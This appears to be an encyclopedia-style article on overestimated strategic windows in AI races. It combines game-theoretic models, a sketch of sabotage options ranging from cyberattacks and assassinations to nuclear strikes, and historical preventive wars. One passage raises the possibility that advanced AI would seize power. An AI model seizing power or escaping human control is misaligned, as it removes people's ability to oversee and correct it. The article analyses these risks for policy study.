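# Overestimation of Strategic Windows for Decisive Action on Advanced AI

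## What a strategic window is and how one can be overestimated

A strategic window is a limited period in which a given move would bring a better result than the same move made later. Scholars of war use the idea to explain why a state that expects to weaken may prefer to fight now. Some company executives, government advisers and researchers now apply the same reasoning to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that whoever first builds sufficiently powerful AI could gain lasting superiority over everyone else, and that little time remains to secure or prevent it. A government that hesitates may lose its independence if they are right, but if they are wrong, the same belief could push governments and companies into rushed development, sabotage or even war over a superiority that nobody could have gained.

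It is unclear whether decision-makers usually overestimate such windows or do so only occasionally. For wars between states, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera gives a well-known answer in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, where he calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality". This may not apply to AI, where the technology moves faster and the possible advantage may be larger.

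### Opportunity and vulnerability

A window of opportunity is a strategic window from the point of view of a side that is ahead but expects to lose its lead. A lead is the gap between one actor's AI and another's, which analysts usually measure by the number of months the follower would need to match the leader. A window of vulnerability is a period in which an actor is exposed to a rival's decisive move.

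The two often go together. Suppose that American companies are eight months ahead of their Chinese competitors and expect the gap to close within two years. Washington may see a chance to make its lead permanent, while Beijing may see a period in which it is vulnerable to whatever the Americans build. Beijing then has its own strategic window, because sabotage can only work until the Americans finish a system that would make it futile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that the mere pursuit of such a breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes".

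*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power from specialised chips that developers need to train and run these models.

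### The moves under discussion

Decisive action means a move meant to resolve a rivalry or a danger for a long time. The most familiar proposal is to build a stronger system quickly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

Another option is denial, which means cutting a rival off from chips or models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues for this in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It wants Washington to tighten export controls on advanced chips and to disrupt distillation, the training of one AI model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American frontier systems were at least several months ahead of China's best. It argued that with both measures the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to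 24 months, but that the opportunity to do so might not last long.

A follower is more likely to consider sabotage or attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney ranks these options by severity. The least severe are cyberattacks on training runs and covert damage to data centres, such as cut cables or broken grid connections. Next come the assassination of leading researchers and then conventional missile strikes. The most severe are nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across a continent.

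A leader could also use its lead for safety work, slowing down for some months to test and secure its system before a rival caught up. Anthropic makes the related argument that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

The most that any of these moves could gain is a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) requires that the holder can sustain the position indefinitely. Delaney distinguishes winning from winning without heavy losses, since a state might be almost certain to prevail over any adversary and still suffer badly, for instance if part of the adversary's nuclear arsenal survived. Whether AI could give any state a decisive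 strategic advantage is in dispute, and many claimed windows offer much less, such as a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

### What a belief in a window contains

Someone who believes that a window is open believes several things at once:

1. The lead exists.
2. It will last long enough for the move.
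3. The leader can turn it into a lasting result.
4. The move will work.
5. Waiting would be worse.

People who argue about "the window" are often arguing about different items on this list. In a pitch deck quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That prediction is about how long a lead lasts and leaves open what the leader could do with it. Amadori and colleagues find a longer chain in the writings of people who expect AI to bring dominance, in which automated AI research makes a small lead insurmountable and the leader then uses its AI to gain overwhelming military superiority, which it uses to neutralise its opponents.

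A real and durable lead can still fail on the third item. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that if AI spreads gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

The fourth item depends on the move. A sprint succeeds only if the winner can control what it has built. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced AI would seize power, which would make the strategy a mistake. Sabotage succeeds only if it delays the target significantly. Delaney sets the threshold at six months, and notes that hardened underground data centres, or training spread over many sites, might keep a project going despite attacks.

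The fifth item is the easiest to forget, although the definition of a window depends on it. A move has a window if its chance of success is 20% today and 10% next year, but not if the chance rises to 30% next year, however urgent the move feels. The comparison also depends on what the rival does in the meantime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no actor is guaranteed to race, and that a state which holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. If so, sprinting helps create the danger meant to justify it. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless.

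A belief in a window of vulnerability also requires a judgement about the rival's intentions. Patell and Guest point out that America's adversaries might doubt whether a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten their survival. An adversary can be right about the first two and still badly misjudge US intentions.

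### How errors multiply

A window exists only if all its parts hold, so its probability is the product of the parts' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier parts holding. For example, an actor might assess three parts and give each a probability of 0.9 when the true values are lower.

| Judgement | Actor's estimate | True value | Overestimated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead exists | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
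| It is convertible into a lasting result | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| The move will work | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| All three together | 0.73 | 0.16 | 4.6 |

The actor estimates a 73% chance when the true chance is 16%. None of its individual errors is outlandish, and it is nearly right about whether the lead exists. If it makes a fourth judgement, that the lead will last long enough, and puts the probability at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6, its overall estimate falls to 66% and the true chance falls to just under 10%.

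These numbers are invented, but Delaney has published an estimate of the same form for the claim that the threat or use of sabotage would stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. He estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States got there alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay the American effort by at least six months, and if it does so, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25%. Raising each figure by ten points would make it 39%, and lowering each by ten would make it 15%. People can reasonably disagree by more than ten points on questions like these, so the 25% should not carry much weight. The estimate is useful because critics can see which of the three steps they dispute.

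Multiplying probabilities can also make a window look less likely than it is. Suppose that AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability, and that each of three judgements has a 0.9 chance of holding in the fast case and a 0.3 chance in the slow one. Each judgement then has an average probability of 0.6, and multiplying the averages gives 22%, but the right answer is 38% because the judgements tend to hold or fail together. A similar correlation is plausible for AI. If systems that automate research set off very rapid progress, the same acceleration would lengthen the lead and make it easier to convert into a lasting result. A breakdown can also underestimate a window by considering only one route to that result, for instance by counting only military routes when economic pressure might be enough. A sceptic can make any window look negligibly unlikely by splitting a single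 route into enough steps.

### Three different mistakes

A false window is one that an actor believes is open but that is closed, much smaller than the actor thinks, or not decisive. For example, a government acts on a false window if it rushes AI development because it believes a six-month lead will let it disarm a nuclear rival, then finds that the rival's submarines are as hard to locate as before.

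Expecting a real window to close sooner than it will is a different mistake. Suppose a company has a lead of 18 months but thinks it has six. It is right that it leads and that the lead matters, but it skips a year of safety testing that it had time for. The remedy is also different, because evidence that the follower needs 18 months to catch up would show that the window is longer than the company thought, not that it is imaginary.

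A missed window is a real one that an actor fails to see or chooses not to use. Delaney describes how China might fail to see one. A larger share of influential people there than in the United States appear to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence, and if the doubters are wrong, China could learn of its vulnerability too late to respond. The usual example of choosing not to use a window is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two guests attribute Washington's failure to exploit the monopoly to ethical, political and normative constraints. A window that a state leaves unused on principle is missed only in a technical sense, and it is also unclear whether the monopoly could have secured lasting dominance.

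### Why a doubtful window can still justify action

Acting on a false window and missing a real one rarely cost the same. Let *p* be the probability that the window is real, *M* the loss from missing a real one, and *F* the loss from acting on a false one. If acting in time avoids *M* entirely, and waiting costs nothing when the window is false, then action is the better bet when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

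If missing the window would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and the actor in the table should move even on the true figure of 16%. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the actor wrongly moves because its estimate is 73%. With these numbers, the overestimate changes the decision only when *M* is between roughly 0.4 and 5 times *F*.

*F* varies enormously between moves. A leader that pauses for safety work and turns out to have had no useful lead loses some months. Export controls reduce sales and goodwill, but a government can lift them. A missile strike on a data centre may start a war between nuclear powers, and a sprint risks humanity losing control of AI altogether, the danger Rendall and colleagues stress most. The same 16% could therefore justify a reversible move with a low *F* and rule out an attack.

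*M* can also be exaggerated. Much of the case for acting on slim odds assumes that the loser of an AI contest loses permanently. Patell and Guest observe that, on this assumption, a government might accept even a risk of nuclear war to protect its sovereignty. But they also note that adversaries might expect an American advantage to be temporary. If that lowers *M* from nine times *F* to twice *F*, the threshold rises from 10% to 33%, and odds of 16% are no longer enough.

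The assumption that waiting does no harm when the window is false is also too optimistic, since rivals act on their own beliefs. Patell and Guest argue that even if a decisive strategic advantage is impossible, the United States could face a higher risk of preventive attack (an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later) because its adversaries think otherwise. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about crises, where unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack. An actor that correctly sees no window may therefore have to defend itself against a rival that mistakenly believes there is one.

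## Formal models of when to act, and what errors of estimate do to them

### Why a declining state may fight

War destroys things both sides could have kept, so two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to divide the prize accordingly without fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a bargain. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising power cannot credibly promise the declining side that it won't demand more once it is stronger.

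A simplified example shows how large the rise has to be. Two states are dividing something worth 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.60. In a war, it would lose 0.10 and the rising state would lose 0.15, whoever wins, so peace saves them 0.25 in total. Fighting now is worth 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 to the declining state, so it will prefer peace only if it can expect at least that much afterwards. The amount it can expect is limited because the rising state will never settle for less than it could get by fighting later.

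| | Power shifts by 0.15 | Power shifts by 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising state's later chance of winning | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| What it could get by fighting later | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Most it can credibly leave the declining state | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Value to the declining state of fighting now | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outcome | Room for a deal | War |

If the true shift is 0.15, any share between 0.50 and 0.60 suits both states better than war. But if the declining state believes the shift will be 0.35, it attacks because its rival cannot make a credible offer. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If the shift is smaller, a deal is available, though talks can still fail for other reasons.

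In this model an error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. A state that mistakes a shift of 0.24 for 0.26 starts a war, while the larger error of mistaking 0.05 for 0.20 has no effect. A state can also see no acceptable deal because it underestimates the costs of war, for example if it correctly expects a shift of 0.15 but puts the combined costs at 0.10. Underestimating the shift can make a state miss a window. If the true shift is 0.35 and the declining state expects 0.15, it waits, and later gets at most 0.40 when it could have had 0.50.

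Fearon points out that a declining state may start a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. He adds that the two states can fight even if neither is wrong about anything and they agree exactly on present and future power. A preventive war is therefore not in itself evidence that someone overestimated a window.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of war, mainly from the commitment problem. In Fearon's model, a rising state can also have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. For AI, this might mean that the leading state caps its own compute or shares access to its models.

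The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. States often bargain over sources of power, such as strategic territory, and advanced chips are plausibly another. Fearon proved in a 1996 paper that a series of such concessions does not lead the weaker side to fight if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. War requires a jump, and Powell adds a formula for how large it must be. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the chance of winning has to jump by at least 0.25. So a government that expects AI to add gradually to national power has much less reason to see a closing window than one that expects a sudden leap, even if both expect the same balance of power in the end.

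The same arithmetic applies to preemptive attack, in which a state strikes because it believes its rival is about to strike. If striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war, no peaceful division can hold. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make other problems worse by narrowing the range of workable deals. He also cites Thomas Schelling's suggestion that two states that both prefer peace might attack because each fears that the other will strike out of fear, and Powell's reply that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. If Powell is right, the spiral would require some error of judgement.

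### Attacks on states that are not arming

The models so far take the shift in power as given. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), study shifts that a state causes by choosing to arm. If everyone can see the choice, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters any large build-up. But if a state might arm in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

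The more likely a strike is to work, the less certain a potential attacker needs to be that its rival is arming. Suppose the attacker would lose 1 if the rival's secret programme succeeded, and would lose 0.2 by striking. If a strike stops a programme half the time, it is worthwhile when the chance that the rival is arming exceeds 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. If strikes work 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%.

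The rival responds to these thresholds by arming just often enough to leave the attacker indifferent between striking and not striking. If it armed more often, the attacker would always strike and arming would be pointless, while if it armed less often, the attacker would never strike and arming would be safe. With the weaker weapon, 60% of strikes hit a state that is not arming, and with the better weapon 75% do.

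The attacker in this example is perfectly calibrated, because it believes there is a 25% chance of a secret programme and there is. It is still wrong three times out of four when it strikes, but these false alarms don't mean that it systematically exaggerates threats.

AI projects may fit this model quite well, since an outside government can see a large data centre but cannot easily tell what its owner is training there. If they do, better sabotage tools would deter some dangerous projects, and a larger share of the remaining sabotage would hit projects that posed no threat.

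### Races in which waiting loses its value

A developer deciding when to deploy a powerful system faces a problem that economists also study in investment. Waiting is valuable when a decision is irreversible and more information is coming, but the risk that a rival will move first can eliminate that value. In a preemption game, each player would like to wait but wants even more to move before the other.

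Suppose a system becomes safer and more useful each year, so that deploying it first is worth 4 in the first year, 6 in the second, 9 in the third and 12 in the fourth. Deploying second is always worth 1. A developer with no rivals waits until the fourth year. If two equally fast developers both plan to wait that long, each has an even chance of being first and expects 6.5. Either would do better by moving in the third year for 9. If both plan on the third year, each expects 5 and would rather move in the second for 6. By the same reasoning, both end up moving in the first year, when each expects 2.5.

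This unravelling can start needlessly if developers misjudge when a rival will be ready or how much second place is worth. If the rival cannot deploy before the fifth year, a developer that knows this can wait and get 12, while one that thinks the rival is ready now acts early and gives up most of that value. If second place is worth 8, two developers that plan to act in the fourth year can each expect 10, and neither gains by moving early, so waiting is stable. Developers that wrongly think second place is worth 1 rush anyway.

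*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) adds the possibility that the system destroys everyone. Tan argues that this danger, however large, does not change when the two players deploy.

Let *V* be the value of the system, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe, *I* the cost of deploying, and *S* the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. The two payoffs are:

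- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Coming second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player deploys when the first payoff exceeds the second. The catastrophe term, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels, leaving (1 − 2*S*)*πV* > *I*. The player therefore deploys once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

Deploying has a positive expected value only above a higher threshold, (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*), which does depend on *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose *π* = 0.8, *D* = 20, *I* = 1 and *S* = 0. Players deploy once *V* passes 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected value only above 6.25. At *V* = 5, deploying first is worth −1 and coming second is worth −4, so both players race. Doubling *D* to 40 raises the upper threshold to 11.25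 but doesn't change the lower one, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without making players less willing to deploy.

### What the cancellation depends on

The algebra is correct, but it compares only the outcome in which this player deploys with the one in which the rival does. At *V* = 5 there is a third outcome, in which nobody deploys and both get 0. Tan deliberately leaves it out, treating the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way.

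The assumption is easy to relax. Let *r* be the probability that the rival will deploy if this player waits, and keep *S* = 0. Waiting is then worth −*r*(1 − *π*)*D*, and deploying is the better choice only if

*πV* − *I* > (1 − *r*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

When *r* = 1, the right-hand side is zero and the condition reduces to Tan's result. When *r* = 0, it becomes the condition Tan gives for a nuclear standoff, where waiting is safe and a larger *D* does deter. Between these extremes, the decision depends on how likely the player thinks its rival is to go ahead. With the numbers above, deploying makes sense if *r* exceeds 25%. If *D* is 40, *r* has to exceed 62.5%. A greater danger therefore does restrain a player who has real doubt that the rival will go ahead. With *D* at 40, a player who puts *r* at 80% when the truth is 40% will deploy and run a risk of catastrophe that it would have declined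 had its estimate been accurate.

Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the player who comes second can share in the benefits, racing becomes less attractive, and at *V* = 5 it stops once the second player's expected share passes 37.5%. Modest spillovers would not be enough to stop it on these numbers. But a developer that expects nothing from second place, when it would in fact receive 40%, would race without good reason.

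Tan lists identical losses from catastrophe as a limitation, but the loss, *D*, would cancel even if one country stood to suffer far more than the other, because each player compares only its own losses. *D* does matter if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The advantage of going first then grows by *D* multiplied by the difference in safety, an increase Tan calls the saviour premium. A player who rates its own system at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.6 gains an extra 4 from going first when *D* is 20 and an extra 8 when *D* is 40, so among players who think their own system is safer, those most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

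Both players can hold this belief, although they cannot both be right. If their systems are equally safe, the entire premium is a mistake. The formula also works in reverse, which Tan does not discuss. A player who rates the rival's system at 0.9 and its own at 0.8 should step aside if *D* is 40, though very few developers seem likely to reach that conclusion about a competitor.

### Models in which restraint can hold

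Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate. The first to succeed receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added risk.

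A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back. If the gain is less than *c*, mutual restraint is stable because neither country benefits from breaking it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, so the countries face a coordination problem.

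For instance, let *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.25 and *c* = 3. The gain from accelerating is 2, which is less than the cost, so restraint can hold. If two governments overestimated the prize *A* as 16, they would calculate a gain of 3.5, and their error would create a prisoner's dilemma.

Tan presents the two models as describing different moments, before a race and during one. They are closer than that. In the RAND game, too, the shared cost cancels once the rival is sure to accelerate, because both countries will pay it anyway. If *q* is the probability that the rival accelerates, holding back is better when

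(1 − *q*) × *c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

This has the same form as the relaxed version of Tan's condition: restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival holds back, multiplied by the expected cost of catastrophe, exceeds the gain from moving first. Tan sets that chance to zero, while Abraham and colleagues leave it open. In the example, a country should hold back only if it thinks the rival is less than 33% likely to accelerate, so even in the hopeful model, a moderate overestimate of the rival's ambition is enough to make the country abandon restraint.

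Beliefs about timing have a similar effect. In a repeated version of the RAND game, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn smaller returns until it does. Suppose accelerating gives a country a net gain of 1 if AGI arrives, but steady development earns 0.2 more in each round without AGI. Restraint is then stable if the chance of AGI per round is 10%, and unstable if it is 30%. A country that overestimates how close AGI is may therefore abandon restraint that still benefits it.

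Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply game theory to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system fully safe. The cost of catastrophe is *C*, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. Working through their formulas for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little randomness about who wins, gives three ranges:

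- Below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. In this model, anyone who thinks losing control of superintelligence would be ten times as bad as winning would be good should want to pause even while a rival races.

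The result is less reassuring when one state leads. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses regardless, but the laggard has a window and races, because racing against a cautious leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

These thresholds are so low partly because the model makes pausing attractive. A state that pauses can still win the race, and if it does, its system is certain to be safe. This resembles careful development more than a moratorium, and a real pause that left some risk, or that gave up the prize, would be harder to sustain. The thresholds also depend heavily on the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, acknowledging considerable uncertainty.

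Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It models the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes make matters worse, and so does repeated play, which helps cooperation in many other games. Root does find, however, that cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

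### Whether knowing more about rivals helps

The earliest formal model of an AI race gives reason to doubt that better intelligence about how far along everyone is would solve the problem of false windows. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the model in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates its equations.

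Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Enmity measures how bad it is to lose to another team, and at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as disaster.

When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.1. For two teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 67%. It falls to 50% if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team without this information must choose one safety level for every race it might be in. A team that learns the race is close cuts safety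 to almost nothing, and the extra care that teams take when they learn of a large lead does not make up for this.

The uninformed teams in this model, though, are uncertain rather than mistaken. A team with a lead of 0.6 that confidently believes its lead is 0.2 will choose a safety level of 0.2, which doubles the risk of disaster from 40% to 80%. Correcting that error would make everyone safer. In the model, information is dangerous when a team that was uncertain learns that a rival is close behind.

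The later papers do not settle the matter. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have complete information and the same perceptions, and they list both assumptions as limitations. Roussel and colleagues do not model uncertainty about relative capability but conjecture, following Armstrong and colleagues, that such uncertainty would make a moratorium easier to sustain. They do include what they call technological uncertainty, and doubling it lowers the two boundaries for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. They describe this as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always wins, so the term captures how loosely speed and capability determine the winner.

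Tan argues nearly the opposite, that uncertainty about a rival's progress is a main reason to hurry. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival was years away, the leader could stop worrying about preemption and take its time. Tan concedes that near the finish the same monitoring could set off a sprint, because a lagging player would see that it was about to lose. The paper makes this case only in words, since its equations contain no uncertainty about the rival. Tan agrees with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that learning the gap is wide reduces the pressure to race, while learning it is narrow increases it. Whether more information helps overall depends on how often the gap is wide.

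### Biased action from unbiased estimates

Selection among actors creates a further problem even if none of them is biased, because those who act are disproportionately the ones whose estimates happened to be too high.

Suppose that a decisive action has a true value of −1, so nobody should take it. Each actor estimates this value without bias, but with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an upward error of more than half a standard deviation and has a probability of 31%. If five actors make independent estimates and any one of them can act alone, the chance that all five hold back is 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 84%.

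Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. The more actors can move alone, the more the outcome depends on the most optimistic of them. In the example, the actors that move estimate the action's value at about +1.3 on average, when its true value is −1. Someone who studied only those actors would find a large and consistent overestimate, even though the average estimate across all actors was exactly right.

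The same effect can mislead a single decision-maker. If a government compares five possible moves, each really worth −1, the most attractive will appear to be worth about +1.3. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The option with the highest estimate tends to be one with a large upward error, so a long list of options for slowing down a rival is likely to include at least one that looks good by chance.

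Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse. Governments and companies read many of the same forecasts, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five acts falls from 84% to about 65%. If they all make the same error, the chance falls to 31%, the same as for a single actor, but if one acts, all five do.

The selection effect also works against some good moves. Suppose the action is now worth +1. If any of five independent actors can take it alone, the chance that nobody does is well under 1%, so real windows for unilateral moves are seldom missed. But if the move needs the consent of all five, as a joint pause might, there is an 84% chance that at least one refuses. On these assumptions, there will tend to be too many sprints and sabotage operations and too few agreements in a world with several capable actors, even if every actor judges both kinds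 of move without bias.

Actors who understand the problem can correct for it. Suppose past experience suggests that moves of this kind are worth −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A new estimate of +1.3 with a standard error of 2 should then shift the expected value only a fifth of the way from −1 to +1.3. The corrected value is about −0.5, so the actor does not move. This correction requires a record of similar cases, which people deciding about superintelligence lack.

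### Beliefs as inputs

Each of these models takes beliefs as inputs. We can calculate from them that a shift of 0.35 leads to war, or that a 63% chance of a rival's deployment justifies deploying first, but not what any government believes the shift or the chance to be, or whether that belief is correct. Nobody has measured quantities such as *V* and *D*, and reasonable people could disagree about them by a factor of ten.

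Behaviour alone does not show whether anyone is mistaken. Tan regards the acceleration of American and Chinese AI work in 2024 and 2025 as consistent with the suicide region. It is equally consistent with the RAND prisoner's dilemma, with two countries stuck in the bad outcome of a coordination game, with an exaggerated belief that second place is worthless, and with companies expecting to make money. Only some of these explanations involve a mistake. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) similarly argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in fighting is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

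Rational models also account poorly for the mistakes real leaders make. A rational leader who met unexpectedly firm resistance in a crisis should conclude that the other side may be stronger than it looked, and should lower the estimated chance of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way, although they often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He took this to suggest that disagreements about relative power may owe more to the limits of human reasoning than to secret information. If so, leaders could stay wrong about who is ahead despite a good deal of contrary evidence, and we can learn how often this happens only from the records of actual decisions.

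## Historical cases of states that saw a closing window

Many leaders who started wars believed that time was against them. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera finds this belief in most of the 30 wars he surveyed, from Sparta's fear of a growing Athens to the American attack on Iraq in 1991. He thinks many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the states that began them.

His evidence that real windows are rare is a list of his own judgments about past cases. He judges ten windows to have been nonexistent or too small to exploit: France's in 1792 and 1870, America's in 1812, the Confederacy's in 1861, Germany's in 1914, 1939, 1940 and 1941, Japan's in 1941 and Israel's in 1956. In his view, states successfully exploited three others: Japan in 1904, Israel in 1967 and America in 1991.

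The list leaves out some wars that he describes as partly preventive and that the attacker won. Frederick the Great attacked Austria in 1740, while it was weak after the death of its emperor, and kept the province of Silesia. Prussia fought Austria in 1866 before Austrian military reforms were complete, and the Prussian army chief wanted war with France in 1870 before French reforms took effect. Adding these three wars changes the tally from ten against three to ten against six. The German entries are also debatable. The attack on France in 1940 succeeded within six weeks, and it looks like a failure only because Germany lost the larger war.

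### How windows cause haste

A closing window gives the declining state a reason to fight now and the rising state an equally good reason to keep the peace until it is stronger. Van Evera argues that these incentives don't cancel out, because a closing window also undermines bargaining. The commitment problem makes the declining state distrust any deal. The rising state hides its grievances and ambitions to avoid provoking an early attack, so those grievances can't be settled. There is also too little time for diplomacy.

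In 1812 the United States went to war with Britain partly because Napoleon was keeping British forces busy. Britain gave way on the main American demand weeks too late to prevent the war. In 1939 Stalin wanted bases in Finland before Germany turned east. He attacked so soon after talks began that the Finns had not realised refusing would mean war.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how extra days of deliberation can lead to a better decision. For the first three days, most of President Kennedy's advisers found the case for an air strike on the Soviet missiles compelling. They moved away from it on the fourth and fifth days, and only a week later did they see the potential of a pledge not to invade Cuba, which resolved the crisis. Haste does not always end badly, though. Paul's *Time Pressure and War Initiation* uses the American decision to attack Iraq in January 1991 as its example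 of leaders under intense time pressure, and that war is one of the three successes on Van Evera's list.

A closing window can make a government reckless even if it would prefer peace. If it expects to be weaker later, war now looks less bad, so it takes bigger risks in a crisis. It may even welcome the crisis as a test of the rival's intentions, reasoning that a rival willing to fight now would have fought later anyway, and that it is better to find out while still strong. German officials reasoned this way about Russia in 1914, and Japanese officials about the United States in 1941. The reasoning is poor because a rival that fights when cornered might otherwise not have attacked.

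### What the studies counted

We cannot infer from these mechanisms how often leaders who see a window act on it, or how often they are right. Van Evera does not try to estimate either. He also skips the direct test, whether wars are more common where windows are larger, because it would need data on windows throughout history. Instead, he studies Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54, checking whether each government became more belligerent as its window opened and whether officials gave the window as their reason. He picked cases with rich records and large or fast-changing windows, and he admits to breaking the usual rules of case selection, including the rule against choosing cases by their outcome.

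Lebow (1984), in *Windows of Opportunity*, started with states that had an opportunity to attack and was sceptical that states act on such opportunities. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, objects that Lebow mostly compared situations in which one state had a favourable military balance, and paid less attention to states that feared losing that advantage. This is a serious limitation because a state that is comfortably ahead and expects to stay there has no closing window, so its failure to attack is weak evidence that states ignore closing windows.

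Levy illustrates his theory with historical examples but does not count cases. He proposes that a state's preventive motive is stronger the faster it expects to decline, the further behind it expects to fall, the more likely it thinks a later war is, and the better its chances of winning now with tolerable losses. Better chances of winning strengthen the motive only up to a point, because a state with an enormous advantage over a weak rival has little to fear yet. In a later article, *Preventive War*, Levy adds that he can think of no case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to cause a war.

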